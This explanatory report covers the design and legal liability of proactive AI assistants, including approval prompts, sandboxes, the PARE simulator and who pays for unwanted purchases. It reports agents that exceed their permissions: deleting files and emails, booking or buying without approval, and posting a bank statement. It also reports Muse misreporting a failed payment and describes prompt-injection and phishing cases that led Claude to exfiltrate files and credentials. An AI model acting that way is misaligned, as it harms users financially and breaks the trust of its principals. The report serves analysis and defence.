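Most of the change is at the lower end. When p is 0.5, asking a careful Ruth is worth 0.5, but asking an inattentive Ruth is worth −1.5. If she is inattentive, the assistant should therefore leave the call alone, and half of the calls she misses this way are ones she would have wanted. At the upper end, when p is 0.9, forwarding the call is worth 1.0. The assistant should ask a careful Ruth, because asking her is worth 1.3, but if she is inattentive, asking is worth only 0.9 and it should forward the call without letting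 her decide.

An assistant that followed this rule would take decisions away from people who were tired or busy. It would also need to track how carefully they read its prompts, which they might find intrusive and insulting. And the rule treats carelessness as a fixed trait, although it depends partly on how often the assistant asks. If Ruth got fewer prompts, she might read them properly, and asking would be worthwhile again.

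Suppose Ruth's assistant considers 40 actions in a day. Ten are serious, such as messages to clients, and 30 are minor, such as changes to reminders. Two of the serious actions are unwanted and would do 8 points of harm each, and two of the minor ones are unwanted and would do 1 point each. If the assistant asks about all 40, Ruth gets bored and approves half of the unwanted actions, so the expected harm is 8 + 1 = 9 points. If it asks only about the ten serious ones, she answers 30 fewer questions, reads each more carefully and approves one in ten of the unwanted serious actions. Both unwanted minor actions go ahead, but the expected harm falls to 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 points.

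This supports Meta's decision to ask less, but only if the assistant correctly identifies which actions are serious. If it classifies one of the two unwanted serious actions as minor, that action goes ahead without a prompt and does 8 points of harm. The total rises to 10.8, which is worse than asking about everything, leaving aside the time she saves. Muse's message containing Robb's home address was easy to misclassify because it looked like an ordinary reply to a buyer.

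### Limits that don't depend on the user's attention

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by putting Claude Code in a sandbox, where it can read files and change those in the current project but can't use the network by default. Within these limits, it works mostly without asking, and prompts fell by 84%. The company later added an automatic mode that approves safer actions by itself and catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour before it takes effect. An overeager text to a friend may be harder to detect automatically than an overeager command.

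A firm limit works even if the user has stopped reading prompts, provided the user can't approve exceptions without reading them. In Claude Code, a tired user can still click to let a command run outside the sandbox. Anthropic took a stricter approach with Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, because its typical users can't be expected to judge a technical command. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no part of the software could make an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent outside so that it could respond even when the virtual machine crashed, but the code it writes still runs inside.

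Ruth's assistant could have similar limits. It might be allowed to draft any message but send only to colleagues, and to archive emails but not delete them. She would then need to read prompts only for messages to clients, suppliers and friends.

Limits can also allow more than their designers realized. Cowork was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it couldn't work without them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account, and every transfer went to an approved address. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything software can do there, and it changed the system to reject keys other than the user's own.

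A prompt must also come before the action it is supposed to control. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it works there. But between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the developer had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the folder's settings while it was starting up, so a command that an attacker had put in those settings could run before the developer could refuse. Anthropic now delays reading the settings until after the developer accepts.

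Sometimes the user gives the harmful instruction. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee instructions to run in Claude Code, presented as a routine request from a colleague. One step copied login details and sent them to an outside server. The employee ran the instructions. When Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, Claude sent the details 24 times. A check on whether the assistant was following its user's wishes would have passed, because the user had supplied the instructions. Blocking access to the login details or to the outside server would still have stopped the theft.

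### OpenClaw and instructions that get lost

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, drew wide attention when she posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Axios doesn't explain why the agent deleted them or whether it was supposed to ask first, so we can't tell from this account whether an approval step failed. Still, people who give an agent access to their email may not expect it to delete anything.

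An assistant that has been told to ask before acting may still act without asking. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task exceeds that limit, the surrounding software often replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. The summary may leave out something important, such as the instruction to ask first.

In an invented example, Ruth tells an assistant on her office computer, "Suggest emails I could delete, but don't delete any until I confirm." After it reads thousands of emails, the software shortens the start of the conversation to "Ruth wants to clear out her inbox", which leaves out her condition. The assistant starts deleting two emails a second, which breaks no instruction it can still read. Ruth is visiting a building site when she sees emails disappearing on her phone. She types "stop", but the assistant won't read new messages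 until it finishes the current batch. If that takes five minutes, it deletes another 600 emails.

A summary can lose a clear sentence as easily as a vague one, so better wording wouldn't have helped much. The condition needs to be in a setting outside the conversation, with separate software checking it before each deletion. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes both Custom Rules and a separate check before dots act. If the check enforces the rules, "ask before deleting email" will still apply however long the conversation gets. Meta's Sentinel could do the same for Muse.

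Users should also be able to stop an assistant without relying on the language model to read a message. A stop button should immediately cut off the assistant's access to the user's accounts, and it should work from any device. This matters especially for an assistant that follows its user across channels, because someone who has been texting a dot may not have the ChatGPT app open or remember where the pause control is.

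Even an instant stop doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. If Ruth's assistant moves emails to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, she can recover them all and loses a few minutes to the failed instruction. Sending 600 emails would be far worse, because she can't retrieve them from other people's inboxes.

### A simulator that asks once per task

Some researchers have built the permission step into the structure of the assistant. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, describe a simulated phone on which one language model plays the user and another plays a proactive assistant. The assistant works in two modes:

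- **Observe.** The assistant follows the user's actions and incoming notifications. It can read information in any app but can't change anything. At the end of its turn, it either waits or proposes a task.
- **Execute.** If the user accepts, the assistant gets full access to every app in the scenario. It works alone and contacts the user only when it finishes or finds the task impossible, and then returns to observing.

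For example, the assistant might see a half-finished shopping list and a text from the user's flatmate saying they are out of soap, and propose adding soap to the list. If the user rejects the proposal, the assistant changes nothing and goes back to observing.

If the observing assistant lost the instruction to ask, that would be much less dangerous here, because it has no tools for deleting or sending. It might propose something foolish, but it couldn't act on the proposal until the user accepted.

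The simulated user has to go through the phone one screen at a time. To send a message, it opens the messaging app, searches for the conversation, opens it and then writes. The assistant can do this with two direct commands. The assistant also gets the full text of each email when it arrives, while the user gets only a shortened notification.

Nathani and colleagues tested seven models on 143 tasks involving communication, scheduling, productivity and everyday life. A language model drafted the tasks and the researchers checked them. Each model attempted every task four times, with at most ten turns per attempt.

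| Model | Turns in which it made a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash completed almost the same share of tasks, but Claude made proposals in about a third fewer turns, an advantage for a person who might tire of prompts. Results also varied between attempts. Claude completed 60.8% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 18.2% all four times. These models are no longer the newest (OpenAI launched its dots with GPT-6 Astra, for example), so the scores are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

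The simulated user accepted almost two-thirds of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen completed fewer than one task in five. The researchers concluded that small models could often work out what the user wanted but couldn't carry it out. A person who approves a sensible plan may therefore still get a bad result, and an approval prompt that describes only the goal doesn't show that risk.

### Asking before the user can judge

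The simulated user sometimes looked for more information instead of accepting or rejecting a proposal. This happened with 17.8% of Claude's proposals, 23.4% of GPT-5's and 74.7% of Gemma's. Nathani and colleagues treat this as a sign that the assistant asked too early. For example, an assistant that has read a whole email may propose a meeting when the user has seen only the first line and can't judge the proposal without opening the email.

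A real user might just tap "accept", so some apparent approval fatigue may come from prompts that arrive before people have the facts. The assistant could wait until the user has read the email, or show the relevant sentence in the prompt. For example, if Ruth's prompt reads only "Move the site visit to Thursday?", she has to guess why. Adding the builder's words, "the crane can't come on Wednesday", would let her decide in a few seconds without leaving the screen.

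The simulation can't show how real people would respond to many such prompts. The researchers told the model that played the user to be strict and reject vague proposals, and they acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce human tiredness or differences in trust. Some people would accept proposals without checking them. Claude's 78% acceptance rate and the 93% that Anthropic found therefore don't show that people are less careful than the simulated user. The tasks also differed, and a developer has usually asked for the work that leads to the prompt.

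### What one acceptance covers

Asking users to approve each task gives them more control than a standing permission does, but in this design a single approval gives the assistant access to every app in the scenario. If Ruth accepts a proposal to move a site visit to Thursday, the assistant might change her calendar, email the builder, text the client, cancel a lunch and tell the client that she was ill on Wednesday. She agreed to the new day, but she probably hadn't thought about the lunch and hadn't agreed to the excuse.

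Risk also builds up over a long task. If each of a task's eight steps has an independent 95% chance of being what Ruth would want, the chance that she would want all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Asking her about each step would bring back approval fatigue. The assistant could instead show her the list of people it will contact and the messages it will send them, ask for her approval once, and ask again only if it needs to go beyond that list. It could change her own calendar without asking, since she can easily reverse those changes.

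The researchers didn't test how an assistant should handle more dangerous actions. They suggest adding a banking app, where a wrong action would do much more harm, to see whether assistants become more cautious about what they propose.

The user also has no say over what the assistant reads before it asks. The four largest models performed about 20 read-only actions per task, and models that read more tended to do better. Reading changes nothing on the phone, but people can object strongly to it, as the dispute over Muse and Signal showed. Nathani and colleagues would prefer that a small model on the phone do the observing and a larger model in the cloud take over only after the user accepts a proposal, so that the user's data stays on the phone until then. They didn't test this arrangement, and the small models' results suggest it could be difficult. Gemma read the least of the seven models,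 and the simulated user accepted fewer than one in five of its proposals.

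## Rides, bookings and purchases nobody asked for: who is bound and who pays

The simulated phone had no banking app, but real assistants already spend their users' money. When an assistant buys something its user didn't want, the user, the seller, the bank or the assistant's maker has to bear the loss. Most of the rules for deciding which of them does were made before these assistants existed.

### Where current assistants stop

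In February 2026 Google announced that Gemini could operate ride and food delivery apps on some Pixel and Samsung phones. If Ruth says "get me a car to the station", Gemini opens the ride app in a window she can watch, enters the destination and prepares the order. According to Google's description at launch, she can stop Gemini at any point and has to confirm the order herself.

Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Users can also watch Muse's browser, take it over or stop the task. OpenAI's Wallet, which became available to US Plus subscribers on 2 December, also completes a purchase only with the user's approval, Ortiz reports.

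By their makers' own rules, none of the three should order a car unless the user asks for it or approves it that day. Ruth's "always allow" for cars permits more than these products do. But a proactive assistant could still notice that she is late and propose a car, and her tap on the prompt would then be the only check on the assistant's guess before a driver is sent.

Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, which can create a card number that works only for the approved purchase. This protects the user's real card number and stops Muse from spending more elsewhere. It doesn't prevent mistakes in the order, so the user still has to check the details. GeekRadar gives the example of shoes that are the right price but the wrong size.

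### Purchases that got past the approval step

A Meta employee said in an internal post that Reuters reviewed that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, Constantin reports. This is one employee's account, and the nature of the mistake depends on what the employee had asked for. Muse may have been asked only to look for a place to stay, or it may have had no such task and wrongly assumed that the employee wanted one. Link's limited card number wouldn't have prevented either mistake if Muse used a card already stored in the employee's Airbnb account.

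In another case, a woman wanted options for replacing a swimsuit she had returned, but the assistant placed an order. It spent the refund from the first swimsuit and skipped the usual confirmation step, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026). The evidence is weak because this Ukrainian article repeats the story from another site and doesn't name the assistant. A very similar case from 2025 is better documented. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it spent $31 on a dozen eggs and delivery.

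"Find me a replacement" is a slightly ambiguous request, even between people. A friend might reasonably buy the swimsuit if it was the last one in Ruth's size. So a separate program should check for approval before payment, however the language model interprets the request.

An assistant can also buy something twice. *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (Le Fil IA, 2026) summarises a journalist's attempt to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica through Meta's Muse agent. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. It had booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees.

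Muse may have tried again because it wrongly classified the first attempt as failed. Payment companies often prevent duplicate charges by giving each purchase its own reference, so that a repeated request with the same reference isn't charged again. This doesn't work if an assistant fills in the hotel's web form again from the beginning, because the hotel then receives two ordinary bookings.

Approval doesn't always protect the user either. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Matt Smith received 72 eggs after his agent added four cartons of 18 to his shopping cart. His list didn't include eggs, and the agent couldn't explain the choice. But Smith had checked out the cart himself, so he would find it hard to argue that he hadn't agreed to buy them.

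### A car ordered on a wrong inference

Suppose Ruth's client rings at 1:20 to put off their meeting until tomorrow, and Ruth forgets to change her calendar. At 1:35 her assistant orders a car, which the "always allow" setting permits. Ruth is on another call and misses the notification. The driver waits, then leaves, and the ride company charges her a $20 no-show fee.

If a human secretary had ordered the car for Ruth, a US court would apply agency law, which covers people who act for others. The secretary would have had actual authority to order it if he reasonably believed, from what Ruth had told him, that she wanted him to. If she had told him to book a car whenever she was running late, he would have had that authority even though the calendar misled him, and she would owe the fee.

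Suppose she had told him always to ask first. He would have no actual authority, but he might still have apparent authority. This exists when the ride company reasonably believes he can book for Ruth, and the belief comes from something Ruth did, such as listing him as a booker on her account. His own assurance to the company isn't enough. If he had apparent authority, Ruth would have to pay the company, but she could claim the money from him because he disobeyed her.

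Ruth can't claim anything from the software, because it isn't a legal person and owns nothing. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, therefore treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it rather than as an agent. On this view the order is Ruth's, much as if she had pressed the button. She might owe the fee even if the assistant ignored an instruction to ask first, whereas under agency law she could argue that the company had reason to doubt the order, for example if it was for 40 cars in an hour.

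The assistant's maker could also be the user's legal agent. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, advise companies that supply buying assistants to consider whether they have become one. One of their examples is a bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. A legal agent owes care and loyalty to the person it represents, so the customer would have a much stronger claim than someone who had used a faulty tool.

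Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract for its users even if no individual knew about or reviewed what it did. Ruth therefore can't avoid the fee just because nobody looked at the order. But section 14 doesn't determine whether she authorised the order. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which is open to dispute when an assistant exceeds its permission.

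Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly. This helps someone who types 100 instead of 1. The rule fits Ruth's case badly because her own assistant made the mistake.

The closest well-known ruling is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The court reasoned that such programs do exactly what their programmers set them to do, so whether there was a mistake depends on what the programmers knew and believed. A language model is much less predictable, and its programmers know nothing about Ruth's meeting, so courts still have to decide whose knowledge counts.

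EU countries and the UK mostly leave the question to their general contract law, under which a court would probably also treat the assistant as Ruth's tool. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission proposed a model law with clearer rules. It attributes an action by software to the person who uses the software for that purpose. An optional exception covers actions that the person couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. The exception would help with an order for 40 cars, but not with an order for one. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

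Ruth should therefore expect to owe the fee. That seems fair to the driver, who carried out the order. The employee with the Airbnb stay has a better argument if they really gave no permission, but the host may have turned other guests away after receiving what looked like a normal booking.

### Disputing the payment

Even if Ruth owes the ride company money, she might hope her bank will refund the payment as unauthorised. The rules vary by place and type of card.

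| Payment | When it is unauthorised | The user's usual share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Someone else made it without actual authority, and the user got no benefit | $50 or less if the user reports it promptly |
| US credit card | Someone else made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the user got no benefit | At most $50 |
| Card in the EU | The user didn't consent in the way agreed with the bank | At most €50, unless the user was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
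| Card in the UK | As in the EU | At most £35, with similar exceptions |

The US debit rule has an exception for shared access. If Ruth gives a friend her card and PIN to buy petrol and he buys a television, the bank can treat the purchase as authorised. Ruth is protected only from payments he makes after she tells the bank he may no longer use the card. If the same exception applies to assistants, a user who hands over card details has little protection when the assistant goes beyond its instructions. But both US rules refer to a "person" other than the user, and courts have not settled whether that includes software. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky".

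In the EU and the UK, a bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. For many online payments, it must also check the user's identity in two ways, such as a code and a fingerprint, and show the amount and who will receive it. These steps work like an approval prompt that the assistant's maker can't switch off. They may not help Ruth, because people often agree in advance to let a ride company charge a stored card for anything they order through their account.

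Under Section 75, British credit card companies also share responsibility if a seller breaks a contract for something costing between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? warns that nobody yet knows whether this protection or chargeback, the card networks' own refund procedure, would apply to purchases within an AI platform. Ruth's fee is too small for Section 75 anyway, and the driver did not break the contract.

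The simplest remedy for the swimsuit would be to return it. EU and UK law let consumers cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days, for any reason. The right doesn't cover passenger transport or accommodation for particular dates, so it wouldn't help with the car or the Airbnb stay. An assistant operating in Europe could reasonably order a swimsuit with less certainty than it would need to book a room.

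The user's response also matters. If Ruth sees the car outside and takes it to the shops, she has accepted the ride and can no longer argue that she didn't authorise it.

### Recovering the money from the maker

Paul reports that Muse's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does. Meta thus tries to make the user bear losses that a disobedient human agent would have to cover. Ruth would also struggle to sue for negligence in the US, because courts often reject such claims when the only damage is lost money.

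Ruth's best argument would be that the company had misled her, but it wouldn't work because she chose "always allow" and the assistant did what the setting described. A customer may have a claim under a state consumer protection law if a company promises to ask before every purchase and its assistant then buys something without asking.

European users have somewhat more legal protection. In the EU and the UK, an unfair term in a consumer contract doesn't bind the consumer, and a term that makes the user pay for every mistake by the assistant might be unfair. Courts have not yet ruled on this for personal assistants. The EU's new product liability rules, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. They compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for an unwanted fare.

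Few people would go to court over $20, so voluntary refunds matter more. Meta describes Muse as the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Shops may also pay to keep customers happy. Fortune (2026) quotes a man who says he would probably complain to the clothing chain Gap and expect a refund if his agent bought a blazer he didn't want, even if Gap had done nothing wrong. He calls this "perceptual liability".

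Whoever pays, the parties need to know what the user allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the user's approved limits and of what each party saw, News Arena India reports. The protocol doesn't determine who bears a loss or how long companies have to keep the evidence. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, considers the protocol no help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. That seems a little harsh, because if Ruth had capped her fares at $30, a record of the cap would help her dispute a $90 ride, though it couldn't show whether she wanted a $20 one.

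### Telling people that software is acting

A ride company's computers process an order the same way whether Ruth or her assistant places it, but the difference might matter to a client reading a text. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that make AI systems for direct interaction with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It clearly covers an AI voice that phones a restaurant. It less clearly covers a single text from Ruth's own number, because a court could see the text either as the assistant interacting with the client or as Ruth using a writing tool.

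The UK has no equivalent general duty. Its consumer law bans businesses from misleading consumers in ways that affect their decisions. It might therefore cover Ruth's messages to a homeowner about an extension, but not her private sale of an old drawing table.

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale. The law defines a bot as an account whose activity is almost entirely automated, so it might not cover a seller who shares an account with an assistant, as Robb did in the keyboard sale. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an older law on automated calls. Software that calls a private individual's mobile with such a voice therefore generally needs that person's consent first. This requirement protects the individual better than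 an introduction at the start of the call.

### Banks and shops that refuse agents

Users and makers can't settle all of this between themselves, because a bank or shop may refuse to deal with an assistant. Banks have found personal agents active in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reports that some agents appeared to exceed their authority, for instance by contacting customer service for the user. Banks are changing their terms to ban agents and reminding customers not to share their login details. Morgan Stanley has banned all third-party access to customer accounts, although it had seen no evidence of rogue agents there.

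Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank won't let agents access customers' accounts and act for them, according to Ma. The problem may still be small. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of the agents his company has blocked and told Reuters that "it's not many".

The banks have good reason to worry, because they may have to refund payments they couldn't have recognised as mistakes, and a password lets an agent move money as well as read a balance. An agent can do harm even when it only reads an account. InternetUA reports that the entrepreneur Shane Mac's agent confused the names of two chats and posted an itemised bank statement in a company-wide Slack channel.

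But a complete ban also stops Ruth's assistant from warning her that her account is nearly empty. Banks already give budgeting programs such as Quicken some access, and Barmann mentions that they might eventually do the same for agents. Read-only access, or a separate account with $200 in it, would limit the damage while still allowing some delegation. If customers share their passwords despite a ban, a bank in Europe might call this gross negligence and refuse a refund.

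Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop in a customer's Amazon account, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026, at an early stage of the case, a federal judge in California found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month, and Ma described the dispute as still going on in November.

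If the judge's reasoning prevails, a user's consent won't be enough to let an assistant into their account on a website. This would weaken the argument that people who may use a site should generally be able to send an agent. Amazon can fairly object to disguised software, which makes it harder to investigate fraud or a mistaken order. But it also has commercial reasons to keep rivals out, because it sells advertising aimed at shoppers and has its own shopping assistant. A rule that agents must identify themselves would prevent the disguise without letting a shop choose its customers' assistants.

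### When the maker earns money from the purchase

Makers have commercial interests too. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Meta runs the world's largest behavioural advertising business and promises that nothing users tell Muse will reach its advertising systems. A maker could keep that promise and still take a share of each sale, because the promise covers only the user's information. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged shops a small fee for each completed order and said the fee didn't influence which products people saw.

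A commission can affect whether an assistant buys, as well as what it buys. Suppose Ruth gains $30 from a car when she needs it and loses $20 when she doesn't. She gains on average if the assistant orders a car whenever the probability that she needs one is above 20/(30 + 20) = 0.4. But if the assistant's maker gets $2 for every order and pays nothing for mistakes, it profits from every order, however unlikely Ruth is to want the car.

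If the maker instead had to refund the $20 for each unwanted car, it would make money only if 20(1 − p) was less than 2, or p was above 0.9. Between 0.4 and 0.9, a maker that cared only about its own profit would want the assistant to ask Ruth first. She would answer more prompts but would rarely pay for a car she didn't need. Even without a duty to refund, the fear of losing customers should push makers in the same direction if users notice the unwanted purchases and blame the assistant for them.

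A biased choice is harder to notice than a ride the user didn't ask for. If the assistant picks the ride company that pays the higher commission, Ruth still gets to her meeting but may pay $3 more than she needed to. Sellers can also try to influence the assistant through the text they write about their own products. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found, using simulated users, that such text can steer an assistant's proposals.

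A human agent generally can't take a commission from the other side without telling the person they act for. If courts treat assistants as tools, that duty to disclose won't automatically apply to the assistants' makers. Legislators could impose it on them, or makers could show the commission next to the price in each approval prompt. Showing the commission would be most useful if the prompt also showed the cheapest suitable alternative, because Ruth can't tell from the commission alone whether she is paying too much.
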